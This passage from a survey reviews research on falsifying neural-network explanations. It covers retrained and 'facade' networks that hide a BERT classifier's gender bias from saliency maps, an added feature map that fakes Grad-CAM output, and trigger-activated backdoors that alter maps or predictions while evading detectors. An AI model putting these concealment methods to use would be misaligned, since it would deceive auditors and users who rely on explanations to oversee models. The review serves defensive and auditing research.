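| Penalty | Method in the penalty | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | LRP | 87.5 (0.6) | 83.2 (3.1) | 26.6 (1.9) |
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89.2 (0.9) | 97.3 (1.9) | 81.8 (0.7) |
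| Top-k | LRP | 96.3 (0.8) | 61.5 (2.4) | 53.8 (2.1) |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 96.0 (0.3) | 99.9 (1.4) | 98.3 (1.3) |
| Centre of mass | LRP | 99.9 (2.0) | 63.3 (2.7) | 51.9 (1.6) |
| Centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0 (1.8) | 67.3 (1.4) | 72.7 (2.0) |
| Class swap | LRP | 94.5 / 95.0 (1.1) | 34.0 / 31.5 (1.4) | 0.0 / 0.0 (2.5) |
| Class swap | Grad-CAM | 1.0 / 70.0 (1.2) | 76.0 / 87.5 (0.2) | 4.0 / 0.0 (2.7) |

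The rates for the three passive penalties come from 10,000 images not used to train the networks. The forger therefore doesn't need to know which images an examiner will use, unlike an attacker who has to alter each input separately.

The class swap was much less reliable. It worked well on VGG19 with LRP and failed on DenseNet121 with both methods. Heo and colleagues suspect this is related to the model's complexity. They also think their threshold may have been too strict, because some of the DenseNet121 maps had visibly changed.

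They summarise the loss in accuracy as about 2 points for top-1 and 1 point for top-5, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses. The averages over the 24 models are slightly lower, at 1.6 and 0.8 points. The worst case, a ResNet50, lost 3.1 and 1.6 points, with top-1 accuracy falling from 76.1 to 73.0 percent. A regulator who has never seen the original model would have no reason to object to 73 percent, but a customer who expects a standard ResNet50 could notice the drop, because the public version's accuracy is well known.

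Heo and colleagues report accuracy but not how often the original and retrained networks give the same answer, so their results don't show that a customer who compares new answers with old logs would miss the tampering.

### Methods that the penalty did not contain

A forger may not know which explanation method the examiner will use. Heo and colleagues therefore also tested their models with methods they had not used in retraining, and the results depended heavily on which method the penalty contained.

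When the location penalty used LRP, plain-gradient maps at the same inner layer changed too, with success rates of 66.8 percent on VGG19, 81.1 percent on ResNet50 and 88.2 percent on DenseNet121. Grad-CAM maps were harder to change, with success rates of 0.8, 42.1 and 35.7 percent, respectively. When the penalty used Grad-CAM, LRP maps hardly changed, with a success rate of 5.8 percent at most. Plain-gradient maps did not change at all on VGG19 and ResNet50, but the success rate on DenseNet121 was 92.1 percent.

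In one case the manipulation worked better on a method it did not target. The class swap targeting LRP on ResNet50 fooled LRP on only about a third of the images, but Grad-CAM on 90.5 percent of them for "elephant" and 75.0 percent for "firetruck". Heo and colleagues attribute the transfer partly to all these methods using gradients in some form, but they have no explanation for why it is so uneven.

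An examiner who computed several kinds of map would therefore have detected tampering in some of these models, especially those retrained to change their Grad-CAM maps. But someone tampering with a model can include several methods in one penalty, and these experiments don't show how much accuracy the model would lose as a result.

SmoothGrad seemed harder to manipulate. Heo and colleagues retrained VGG19 with the plain gradient in the location penalty, and by the time the SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly false, the network had lost around 10 percent of its top-5 accuracy. However, a forger who expected SmoothGrad might do better by using it in the penalty instead.

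### Did only the map change?

Penalising the map could also change what the network relies on. In a linear model, the gradient map is the list of weights, so penalising the score for race would push that weight towards zero, and the model would stop using the race column directly. This would at least partly repair the model rather than just disguise its use of race. A deep network can satisfy the penalty in many ways, some of which change its reasoning and some of which don't, and the penalty does not favour either kind.

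Heo and colleagues checked this on one of their models, DenseNet121 with the top-k penalty and Grad-CAM. They altered the pixels of 10,000 images in order of saliency and recorded how quickly the predictions got worse. When they used the order from the original map, the original and retrained networks got worse at almost the same rate, which suggests that the retrained network still relied on the same parts of the image. When they used the order from the new map, the predictions got worse more slowly than when they altered pixels at random, so the new map was highlighting pixels that mattered less than average. This is good evidence that the map had become false, but it covers only one of the 24 models.

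Heo and colleagues report no such check for the income classifier, the example closest to a real audit. They retrained that network, which had eight convolutional layers, using LRP and a location penalty that set the target scores for "Race" and "Sex" to zero. They give no accuracy figure for it and didn't measure whether the retrained network still treated people differently by race, so it's unclear whether the retraining also removed some of the bias.

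Heo and colleagues also looked for simple ways to expose or prevent the manipulation. They added noise to the weights of a manipulated ResNet50, because small random changes can sometimes reveal that a network is in an unusual state. Its accuracy declined much like the original's, and the false maps mostly remained. Adversarial training, which makes a network's predictions more resistant to small changes in the input, did not prevent the manipulation. Grad-CAM had passed an earlier set of sanity checks, in which researchers randomised a network's weights to see whether the maps responded, but a map that responds to the weights can still be false if someone has chosen the weights to make it so.

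### Drawing a chosen picture

Anders and colleagues wanted more control over both the predictions and the map. Heo and colleagues had asked the retrained network only to classify correctly, while Anders and colleagues asked it to reproduce the original network's outputs:

L = Σ‖g(x) − g̃(x)‖² + γ·Σ‖h̃(x) − hᵗ‖²

Here g and g̃ are the outputs of the original and manipulated networks, h̃ is the manipulated network's map, and hᵗ is the forger's target map. The sums run over the training images. The experiment used γ = 4 and a picture of the number "42" as the target for every image, so a success would be obvious at a glance.

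They tested this in 2020 on three collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). They used a four-layer network for the first two and VGG16 for the third. On test images, the manipulated maps showed a "42", and their structural similarity to the target was about 0.8 (identical pictures score 1). According to the main text, accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent, and the mean squared error between the probabilities from the original and retrained networks was about 0.001.

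The appendix shows that these figures fit the simpler images better than the photographs. The ranges below cover the four explanation methods that Anders and colleagues attacked.

| Dataset | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy lost (points) | Mean squared error of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.97 | 0.01 to 0.13 | 0.0011 to 0.0013 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.72 | 0.04 to 0.24 | 0.00004 to 0.00015 |
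| CIFAR-10 | 92.47 | 0.39 to 0.94 | 0.006 to 0.009 |

The largest loss in accuracy is under one point, so an ordinary accuracy test would be unlikely to raise suspicion. But all these datasets have only ten classes and tiny images. Heo and colleagues' models lost more accuracy on ImageNet, even with much cruder changes to the maps, so it is uncertain how much a model would lose there if its maps had to show a detailed picture like the "42".

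The four methods were plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and a version of LRP. Anders and colleagues state that a single model fooled the first three, which would weaken the advice to compare several kinds of map. But their appendix lists a separate accuracy for each method, which suggests that each had its own model. The result for Integrated Gradients matters in either case because their theorem does not cover that method. It also counts against the idea, which the SmoothGrad result might suggest, that combining gradients from many points makes a method safe.

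Retraining the weights to change the map doesn't require replacing ReLU with a smooth function. The gradient of a ReLU network is a product of the weights along its active connections, so changing the weights can change the gradient directly. Moving the input within one linear piece of the network leaves the gradient unchanged, so someone who alters the input instead has a reason to replace ReLU, at least while searching for the alteration. A forger who kept that replacement in the finished model would have changed its architecture as well as its weights.

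The appendix is consistent with this. It describes ReLUs in the four-layer network and says that all manipulated models were made by fine-tuning the originals. It mentions no change of activation function, though it does not explicitly rule one out.

### From saliency maps to neurons and circuits

Between 2023 and 2024, researchers applied the same method to explanations of a network's internal parts. Examiners use feature visualisation to find out what activates a single neuron or channel (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern). They can pick the dataset images that activate it most, or start from random noise and adjust the pixels to maximise the activation.

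In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) attacked the version of activation maximization that picks real images. They retrained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to lower the activations of each channel's top images while keeping the network's outputs close to the original. In the fifth convolutional layer, images of different subjects replaced the original top images, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. They could also push pictures of goldfish into the top ten images of many channels at once. The first layers were harder to manipulate, probably because they detect edges and colours that later layers depend on.

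Their fairwashing test includes the measurement that the income example lacks. They chose 200 neurons whose top images related to people and retrained AlexNet to make these neurons respond more evenly to images of the two genders. For one neuron, the balance between the genders in its top 30 images almost doubled, but the network's own bias barely changed. The gap between the genders in how often it recognised actual baseball players went from 76.9 to 73.1 points, and accuracy did not fall. So this kind of explanation, at least, can look fairer while the decisions stay almost as unfair.

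Images that start from noise turned out to need a different attack, since they hardly changed in these experiments. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, used the fact that the search for such an image passes through inputs that look nothing like real photographs. Let q be the current image in the search and qᵗ the image that the forger wants the examiner to see. They retrain the network so that, in the region between the usual starting points and qᵗ, the neuron's activation is approximately

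C − (γ/2)·‖qᵗ − q‖²

where C and γ are constants. The gradient of this function is γ(qᵗ − q), which points straight at the target, so each step of the search moves closer to it. A second term keeps the activations on real images close to their original values. As in the bank example, the forger changes the function where there are no data.

With small networks, the search produced almost exactly the chosen image. With ResNet50, where the chosen image showed a Dalmatian and a tennis ball, the result had the dog's eyes and fur and the ball's green color, but not the layout.

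A circuit is a more ambitious kind of explanation, a small subnetwork that is supposed to account for what one channel does. One way to find circuits is to score each weight by its value times the gradient of the channel's activation with respect to that weight, and keep the groups of weights with the highest scores. This is much like gradient times input, applied to weights instead of pixels. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) first built an attack that changed both kinds of feature visualisation at once but had little effect on circuits. In the example they show, at least half the channels in each earlier layer of the circuit remained after the attack.

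Nanfack and colleagues then put the circuit scores into the penalty and trained the network so that the highest-ranked groups of weights would fall below the others. This changed the circuits substantially while AlexNet kept about the same accuracy, making it another case in which an explanation appeared robust until someone attacked it directly. The attack worked less well when they targeted several circuits at once, so an examiner who looks at many parts of a network may be harder to deceive than one who looks at a few.

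### Transformers and language models

Most of these networks are convolutional, but most recent AI systems, including language models and many image models, use a different architecture, the transformer. Bareeva and colleagues provide the closest evidence on transformers. The current version of their paper includes ViT-L/32, a transformer that classifies images, and the image part of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For ViT-L/32, the manipulated visualisation reproduced the target image's layout more than its details. They also found that manipulation worked better in networks with more parameters, so size alone may not protect a model.

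Training on a penalty that contains gradients requires computing second derivatives, which Bareeva and colleagues say can be difficult in some architectures. For ViT-L/32, they specified target activations instead of target gradients. Someone forging saliency maps for a large transformer might need a similar workaround.

Newer work on saliency maps has mostly altered the input. *eXIAA* (2025) attacks plain gradients and Integrated Gradients this way in ViT-B/16, another image transformer. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) changes the image to alter CLIP's maps of which image regions match a text. On ImageNet, the most highlighted regions before and after the attack overlapped by 0.45 to 0.55 (1 means identical), and the predicted probabilities moved by at most 0.004. These CLIP maps don't use gradients, and neither attack changes the weights, so the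 results are little evidence of what retraining could do.

Babadi and Karimipour note that existing attacks on explanations mostly target image-only classifiers. In 2020, Anders and colleagues named language as a direction for future work. A limited search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no attempt to retrain a large language model to produce misleading saliency maps, although such work may exist. The success rates and accuracy losses above describe image classifiers from 2019 and 2020, and could be higher or lower for current language models.

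## Adding a network part that supplies misleading gradients

Retraining a network to change its saliency maps can reduce its accuracy, because the same weights have to produce both the predictions and the misleading gradients. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) tried this on natural language processing (NLP) models in preliminary experiments for *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, and accuracy dropped noticeably. They therefore left the trained network unchanged and added a smaller one, which they call a facade. The facade has almost no effect on the predictions, but its gradients are large for words an attacker chooses, so it supplies most of the saliency map.

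### How the facade takes over the map

A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, the word's embedding. Wang and colleagues give word i the score

aᵢ = |∇ᵢL · xᵢ| / Σⱼ |∇ⱼL · xⱼ|

where xᵢ is the embedding, L is the loss for the class that the model predicts, and ∇ᵢL is the gradient of that loss with respect to the embedding. This is gradient times input, scaled so that the scores in a text add up to 1.

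To train the facade g, they minimise

−λ · Σ aⱼ − H(g(x))

The sum runs over the words that the forger wants to highlight. H is the entropy of the facade's predictions, which is highest when every class gets the same probability, and λ is 1,000. The first term therefore pushes the facade's scores onto the chosen words, and the second stops it from favouring any class. The merged model adds the facade's outputs to those of the original network f:

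f̃(x) = f(x) + g(x)

The gradients also add up. Suppose a film review has three words, and the original network's terms ∇L · x for them are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so the second word gets 80 percent of the total. If the facade adds 8, 0 and 0, the merged model's terms are 8.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the first word gets 90 percent. The prediction stays the same as long as the facade's outputs are small. As in the bank example, the original evidence is still in the gradient, but much larger values obscure it.

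The facade has to change the differences between the logits, because an equal shift to every logit cancels in the loss. These changes must be small but vary very steeply with the input.

The training formula rewards the share of the facade's own gradient that falls on the chosen words. It does not compare the size of this gradient with the original network's. The forger needs the facade's gradient to be much larger, but in the experiments it was not always.

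### Merging two networks into one

A forger could simply run the two networks side by side and add their outputs, but anyone who opened the model would see both. Wang and colleagues describe how to combine them layer by layer for transformers. The merged embedding of a word is the original network's embedding followed by the facade's. Each linear layer, which multiplies its input by a table of weights, gets the table

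[ W_f  0 ]
[ 0  W_g ]

where W_f and W_g are the weights of the original network and the facade. The zeros keep the two halves from influencing each other. Transformers also rescale the numbers inside each layer, and the merged model does this separately for each half. Attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different words, already runs in several parallel units called heads, so the facade's heads can sit next to the original ones. The two halves meet only at the output.

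The blocks of zeros would look odd to someone who inspected the weights. A forger can break up the blocks by shuffling the rows and columns, and can replace the zeros with small random numbers. Wang and colleagues say these changes did not affect the output in preliminary experiments, but they did not study concealment further.

### What it did to the predictions

The original networks were versions of BERT-base, a transformer language model from 2018, which Wang and colleagues trained for four tasks:

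- deciding whether a film review is positive or negative
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (inference)
- finding the answer to a question in a passage
- deciding whether a biography describes a surgeon or a physician

The facade was a much narrower transformer, with 256 numbers per word where BERT-base has 768. They trained one version to highlight the first word of the text and another to highlight stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "of". Accuracy, in percent, changed as follows:

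| Task | Original | With first-word facade | With stop-word facade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 92.7 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| Inference | 90.7 | 90.5 | 90.4 |
| Biographies | 95.85 | 95.53 | 95.53 |
| Questions, exact match | 77.0 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Questions, F1 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 83.3 |

Exact match counts only answers identical to the reference answer, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. On the biography task, the loss amounts to one of the 313 biographies in the validation set. The stop-word facade substantially reduced performance only in question answering, where exact match fell by 3.6 points.

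Wang and colleagues also found that the merged and original models gave the same answer 99 percent of the time for reviews and 98 percent for inference. They report no figure for the other two tasks. A customer who compared new answers with old logs would find one or two changes in every hundred, few enough to pass for an ordinary update.

### What it did to the saliency maps

The next table shows how often the highest-scoring word was one that the facade favoured, in percent, before and after the merge.

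| Task | Favoured words | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | First word | 8.3 → 99.5 | 7.9 → 98.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| Reviews | Stop words | 13.9 → 97.2 | 12.5 → 95.5 | 10.0 → 10.0 |
| Inference | First word | 0.6 → 98.3 | 1.1 → 97.1 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| Inference | Stop words | 5.1 → 79.2 | 4.9 → 72.1 | 4.0 → 3.9 |
| Questions | First word | 0.5 → 49.0 | 0.4 → 62.7 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
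| Questions | Stop words | 12.1 → 40.8 | 12.8 → 40.3 | 7.9 → 13.6 |
| Biographies | First word | 5.8 → 97.4 | 6.4 → 87.9 | 1.0 → 2.9 |
| Biographies | Stop words | 2.9 → 87.9 | 1.9 → 78.9 | 2.9 → 6.7 |

For reviews, the first word's average share of the plain gradient map rose from 6.2 to 67.8 percent. In question answering, it rose only from 1.0 to 11.4 percent, even though the facade on its own ranked the first word highest 99.7 percent of the time. The facade's gradient was apparently too small to outweigh the original network's.

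SmoothGrad gave almost no protection against the facade, although Wang and colleagues did not train the facade against it or any other particular method. SmoothGrad worked better against Heo and colleagues' retrained VGG19. The facade's gradients probably point the same way throughout the range of the noise, so averaging does not remove them.

Integrated Gradients hardly changed in most cases, because its scores add up to a change in output and the facade's output barely changes. Wang and colleagues weakened this resistance by also suppressing the original network's gradients. They trained it for one more pass over the data with the loss

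3·L + Σⱼ |∇ⱼL · xⱼ|

which keeps the predictions accurate while making every word's gradient small. After they merged this network with the first-word facade, Integrated Gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8 percent of reviews, up from 2.2 percent for the original. The stop-word version reached 46.7 percent. Accuracy stayed within half a point of the original. On inference, however, the same step brought Integrated Gradients only to 5.6 and 6.2 percent, and Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. They didn't report the step for the other two tasks. It also changes the original network, so the forger can no longer be sure that the merged model reasons as before.

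To see whether the method depends on BERT, the researchers repeated the review task with an LSTM, an older kind of language network that reads a text one word at a time. The first word ranked highest in 81.2 percent of plain gradient maps, up from 2.1 percent. In Integrated Gradients maps, it ranked highest less often (3.8 percent, down from 6.1), but its average share of the map rose from 5.2 to 18.1 percent.

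These models are small by current standards, and searches turned up no test of the facade method on a newer language model. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tested seven saliency methods on large language models and found that they consistently gave some importance to irrelevant text. A false map might therefore attract less attention in a newer model, because an examiner used to seeing irrelevant words score highly has less reason to suspect tampering.

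### Other tools that rely on gradients

Examiners also use gradients to decide which words to remove or replace. Input reduction repeatedly deletes the lowest-scoring word as long as the prediction stays the same, and the words that remain are supposed to be the important ones. With the stop-word facade, stop words made up 61.5 percent of what remained of a review, compared with 21.7 percent for the original model. In 28.3 percent of reviews, only stop words remained, up from 4.8 percent for the original model. The merged model does give the same prediction for the remaining words, but the examiner draws the wrong conclusion about which words mattered in the full text. In question answering, the share of stop words rose only from 24.2 to 28.1 percent.

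HotFlip replaces the word with the largest gradient, then the next, until the prediction changes. The first-word facade made it waste one replacement. HotFlip could change the prediction for 31.7 percent of reviews by replacing one word in the original model, and for 31.4 percent by replacing two in the merged model, so after the first replacement it found the words that mattered about as well as before. The stop-word facade was more effective because HotFlip replaced all the stop words first. Wang and colleagues call HotFlip nearly useless against this facade.

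### Hiding a gender bias

The biographies test most closely resembles the income story. Wang and colleagues removed nine out of ten female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so the classifier could learn to rely on gender. They then merged this classifier with the stop-word facade they had trained for film reviews. A forger could therefore make one facade and reuse it in models for other tasks.

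They measured the average score of gendered pronouns such as "he" and "her":

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.021 | 0.023 |

The average word scored about 0.015, so pronouns on the plain gradient map went from 15 percent above average before the merge to 56 percent below average after it. An examiner would conclude from this map that gender hardly matters. With Integrated Gradients, pronouns scored 43 percent above average before the merge and 54 percent above average after it, so the bias remained visible.

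Even without the facade, the plain gradient map gave only a weak warning, since a score 15 percent above average is easy to overlook in a biography of around 70 words. It is also slightly puzzling that the pronouns lost importance. Wang and colleagues took their stop words from NLTK, a common software toolkit whose usual list includes "he" and "her", and they don't explain why the facade did not highlight these too.

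Retraining Heo and colleagues' income classifier may have removed some of its bias along with the traces of that bias. This experiment leaves less doubt, because the merged model still contains the biased network with all its weights unchanged, and the accuracy differs by one biography. The decisions must therefore be almost exactly as biased as before, even though the map looks fairer.

### Adding one feature map to an image classifier

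A year earlier, in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) added parts to VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, to falsify its Grad-CAM maps. Grad-CAM sums a network's feature maps, weighting each by its gradient, so an added feature map with very large values and a very large gradient will dominate the result.

VGG-16 has 512 feature maps in its last convolutional layer. In the simplest attack, Viering and colleagues add one more, which has the value 100 in every cell regardless of the photograph. The next layer multiplies each of these cells by 100. Since the network first shrinks the map to 7 by 7 cells, every unit in the next layer receives an extra

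49 × 100 × 100 = 490,000

The forger subtracts 490,000 from each unit's constant term, so the outputs stay the same. But the gradient with respect to the new feature map is large because the map's weights are large, so Grad-CAM shows a uniform block of colour. To show a picture instead, such as the smiley face Viering and colleagues used, the forger adds it to the map and adjusts the subtraction.

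Unlike the facade, neither version changes the function the network computes, so the plain gradient map of the input would stay the same. Accuracy on the ImageNet validation set went from 71.592 to 71.594 percent, a difference of one photograph out of 50,000, which Viering and colleagues attribute to rounding errors.

A map that shows the same smiley for every photograph gives the forgery away. Viering and colleagues therefore built a version in which a small network with random weights draws a different map for each photograph. To give this map a large gradient, they add the following amount to every logit:

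0.01 × (10,000·s mod 1)

where s is the sum of the map's cells, and "mod 1" keeps only the part after the decimal point. The amount never exceeds 0.01, but it rises with a slope of 100 before dropping back to zero. It works like the small, steep wave in the earlier section, with straight teeth instead of curves.

This again shifts all logits by the same amount, so the false map would disappear if the examiner applied Grad-CAM to a probability. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) also identifies reliance on a single logit as a weakness of standard maps of this kind.

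Random maps conceal how a model works, though they don't help make a biased model look fair. Viering and colleagues suggest that a company might use them to distribute a model without revealing its methods, or to make it harder for others to find inputs that fool the model.

### A false map that a sticker switches on

Someone who looks at many random maps may notice that they make no sense. In their last version, Viering and colleagues avoid this by changing the map only when a small black-and-white smiley appears in the photograph. They replace the random network with a single filter that detects the smiley. Without a smiley, the filter outputs zeros and Grad-CAM gives the original explanation. When the filter detects a smiley, it outputs very large values at that position, and the map highlights the smiley.

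They tested this by placing three smiley stickers at random positions in each validation image. Accuracy fell from 71.592 to 69.048 percent, but the original network's accuracy fell by exactly the same amount, so the stickers caused the loss by covering parts of the images. The maps almost perfectly matched the forger's target when the stickers were present and the original maps when they were absent. An examiner who never sees an image with the sticker would therefore find nothing wrong.

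Any other map could replace the one that highlights the sticker. Viering and colleagues point out that some systems use maps to locate things, for example to show a doctor where a tumour is. A false map could do harm in such a system even if the classification is correct. However, their filter barely responds to a perfect copy of the smiley, so a photograph of a printed sticker, with its slightly different pixels, would probably not trigger it.

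### What each addition costs

The extra feature map, with its filter and its connections to the next layer, adds only about 205,000 parameters to VGG-16's 138 million, an increase of 0.15 percent. The network that draws the random maps needs fewer than 900 more. None of these attacks requires training, because Viering and colleagues calculate the new weights, copy them from the smiley or choose them at random.

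Adding a facade makes the model larger. A square linear layer in BERT-base has 768 × 768 weights, and in the merged model it has 1,024 × 1,024, an increase of 78 percent. Three eighths of the merged layer's weights are zeros that separate the two networks. Wang and colleagues describe the merged model as the same size as BERT-large, a standard larger version, and they could run it with BERT-large's code, but that alone doesn't show that it would pass as BERT-large. In the LSTM test, the facade was as large as the network it disguised. Training a facade took less than two hours on a Tesla K80, already an old graphics card in 2020, but not every attempt produces a good one. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) recommend in their published code, *Facade*, watching the scores during training and choosing by hand which version to merge.

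Both methods usually reduce accuracy by less than the 1.6 points that Heo and colleagues' retrained networks lost on average, though the models and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. Viering and colleagues' method lost no accuracy because its additions cancel exactly. The facade's outputs are only approximately uniform, so they can change a close decision, but in most tests accuracy fell by half a point or less.

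The facade built by Wang and colleagues deceives both plain gradients and SmoothGrad. Viering and colleagues tested only Grad-CAM, though they expected that versions of their manipulated network with a steep addition to the logits could also mislead methods based on the input gradient. Viering and colleagues could choose exactly what the examiner sees, while the facade produced crude maps. A map that ranks "the" above every other word in a biography hides the bias but looks suspicious. Wang and colleagues did not try to make a facade that highlights believable evidence, such as medical terms.

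The extra feature map is also easier to find. Viering and colleagues admit that anyone who diagrams the architecture or reads the code may easily discover the change. Later work on feature visualisation faces the same trade-off. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) adds a circuit of six units to a network, including one that distinguishes real photographs from the artificial images produced during visualisation. The manipulated unit still responds to feathers in real photographs, but its visualisation shows a donut. Bareeva and colleagues expect such a circuit to reproduce the manipulator's chosen picture better than their own retraining method does, because one unit can store the picture exactly, but the circuit requires a change to the architecture.

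## Maps that mislead only when a trigger is present

A retrained network or a facade falsifies the maps of ordinary inputs, so an auditor who tests the model at least sees false maps. Viering and colleagues modified a network so that it gives a false map only when the photograph contains a smiley sticker. An auditor who tests it on photographs without the sticker sees only the original maps. Later researchers got the same effect by training a network rather than adding parts to it, and some also made the trigger change the prediction. Security researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor.

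Testing more randomly chosen inputs does little to expose a backdoor. If a fraction p of all inputs contains the trigger, the probability that n test inputs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an artificial pattern that never occurs in ordinary inputs, p is zero, so this kind of testing will never find it. If one input in 1,000 contains the trigger, an auditor who tests 1,000 inputs has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one false map, but she would still have to recognise a single odd map as a sign of tampering.

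### A photo filter as the trigger

Fang and Choromanska (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, trained image classifiers to keep the correct label but change the map when the trigger is present. They started with a trained network and continued its training on ordinary images and on copies with the trigger. Apart from a common scale factor, the loss was

β·L_C + α·L_S for ordinary images
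β·L_C + L_P for images with the trigger

L_C is again the classification loss. L_S penalises any difference from the original network's map, which keeps the maps of ordinary images close to the originals. L_P has a targeted and an untargeted version, which closely resemble the location and top-k penalties of Heo and colleagues but apply only to images with the trigger.

For photographs of 200 bird species, the trigger was "Nashville", a popular photo filter. For chest X-rays, it was a moiré pattern, the wavy lines that often appear when someone photographs a screen. A doctor who photographs an X-ray on a monitor could set off such a trigger without knowing it.

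Fang and Choromanska attacked three saliency methods: Grad-CAM, the plain gradient of the loss, and VisualBackProp, which traces activations back through the network without using gradients. The table gives the percentage of triggered images whose map they counted as falsified.

| Method | Version | VGG19 (birds) | ResNet50 (birds) | DenseNet121 (X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Targeted | 99.5 | 99.8 | 83.7 |
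| Grad-CAM | Untargeted | 98.1 | 99.7 | 88.0 |
| Plain gradient | Targeted | 79.1 | 43.5 | 75.0 |
| Plain gradient | Untargeted | 59.6 | 47.1 | 63.1 |
| VisualBackProp | Targeted | 99.7 | 99.9 | 94.0 |
| VisualBackProp | Untargeted | 96.4 | 77.3 | 99.2 |

The thresholds for success were chosen separately for different networks and methods after the maps had been examined, so small differences between the rates mean little. In every model, at least 90.7 percent of the maps for ordinary images remained correct by the same thresholds.

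Plain gradients were the hardest to falsify, and attacking them usually reduced accuracy the most. VGG19 correctly labelled 80.6 percent of ordinary bird photographs before any attack, 79.9 percent after the targeted attack on Grad-CAM, and 73.3 percent after the same attack on plain gradients. Fang and Choromanska also trained networks that falsified the maps from all three methods at once, and these were about as accurate as the networks that falsified the maps from one.

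In tabular data, a trigger can be a combination of ordinary values. In one example, a small network predicts whether a customer will default on a credit card payment, and the trigger is a record that lists both education and marital status as unknown. The map ranks sex highest when the trigger is present, and credit balance and payment history highest otherwise. This is the reverse of fairwashing, since the false map makes the model look biased. An auditor could also come across this trigger by accident, because real records often have missing entries.

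### Why backdoor detectors missed it

Most backdoor detectors assume that a trigger changes the prediction. Neural Cleanse, for instance, searches for a small pattern that would make the model assign images of other classes to one particular class. It flagged none of the networks that Fang and Choromanska tested, which is unsurprising because their trigger does not change the predicted class.

They conclude that the other defences they tried were also ineffective, but some of those results are mixed. Activation Clustering checks whether clean and triggered inputs form separate groups in a network's internal activations. In 6 of 24 tests they did, with fewer than 5 percent of the images in the wrong group. However, the tests included triggered images, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger would not have. Smoothing the images before classification did nothing against the photo filter.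 On X-rays it reduced the success of the targeted Grad-CAM attack from 83.7 to 17.5 percent, but the untargeted attack on VisualBackProp still worked on 73.7 percent of the images.

### Changing the prediction as well

A trigger that also changes the prediction should stand out in a faithful map. *Explainability Matters* (2021) showed this with an ordinary backdoor in a chest X-ray classifier. When the trigger was present, the Grad-CAM map shifted towards its location at the breastbone. *What Do You See?* (2020) used planted triggers to grade saliency methods, judging the best map of a triggered image to be one that highlights only the trigger.

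Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023), in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, trained networks to change the prediction and falsify the map together. For each training image x, they minimised

(1 − λ)·L_C + λ·D(h(x), rₓ)

where h(x) is the network's map, rₓ is the map the attacker wants for that image, D measures how different the two are, and λ sets how much the map counts. For ordinary images, rₓ is the original network's map. For triggered images, the attacker's choice of label and map gives three scenarios:

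- a fixed false map, with the correct label and a white square as the map
- a distraction (the researchers call it a red herring), with the label "automobile" for every image and a map that draws attention away from the trigger
- full disguise, with the label "automobile" and the original map of the same image without the trigger

The main experiments used the CIFAR-10 photographs and ResNet20, a small convolutional network. The trigger was a 4-by-4-pixel white square with a black border in the bottom right corner, covering 1.6 percent of the image. Half of the retraining images contained it. Noppel and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth function during retraining but put it back before testing, so the finished network had its original architecture.

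They attacked plain gradients, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, which uses LRP scores to weight a network's feature maps. The table reports differences between maps as structural dissimilarity, which is 0 for identical maps and about 0.5 for maps with no structure in common. By this measure, the "42" maps of Anders and colleagues differed from their target by about 0.1. The original network's accuracy was 91.9 percent.

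| Scenario | Method | Accuracy without trigger (%) | Change in map without trigger | Triggered images with the label the attacker wants (%) | Difference from the map the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed false map | Plain gradient | 91.8 | 0.248 | 87.0 | 0.086 |
| Fixed false map | Grad-CAM | 91.7 | 0.063 | 88.4 | 0.055 |
| Fixed false map | Relevance-CAM | 91.0 | 0.105 | 89.0 | 0.035 |
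| Distraction (square) | Plain gradient | 91.8 | 0.230 | 100 | 0.068 |
| Distraction (square) | Grad-CAM | 91.8 | 0.023 | 100 | 0.028 |
| Distraction (square) | Relevance-CAM | 91.7 | 0.029 | 100 | 0.028 |
| Full disguise | Plain gradient | 91.9 | 0.140 | 100 | 0.197 |
| Full disguise | Grad-CAM | 91.2 | 0.037 | 99.9 | 0.082 |
| Full disguise | Relevance-CAM | 91.1 | 0.058 | 100 | 0.111 |

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one point in every case. The Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM maps of these images stayed close to the originals, but the plain gradient maps changed noticeably. Someone with the original network could see that change, but a customer usually has nothing to compare the maps with.

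A white square would look strange to an analyst, so Noppel and colleagues also tried less obvious distractions. One was a blurry random pattern, which would suggest to an analyst that the explanation method had failed on that image. Another inverted the original map, so that the least important regions appeared most important. Inversion worked fairly well for Grad-CAM, with a difference of 0.104 from the desired map, but for plain gradients the difference was 0.498, about the same as for an unrelated map. Plain gradient maps consist of scattered bright spots, which makes it hard to light up large areas.

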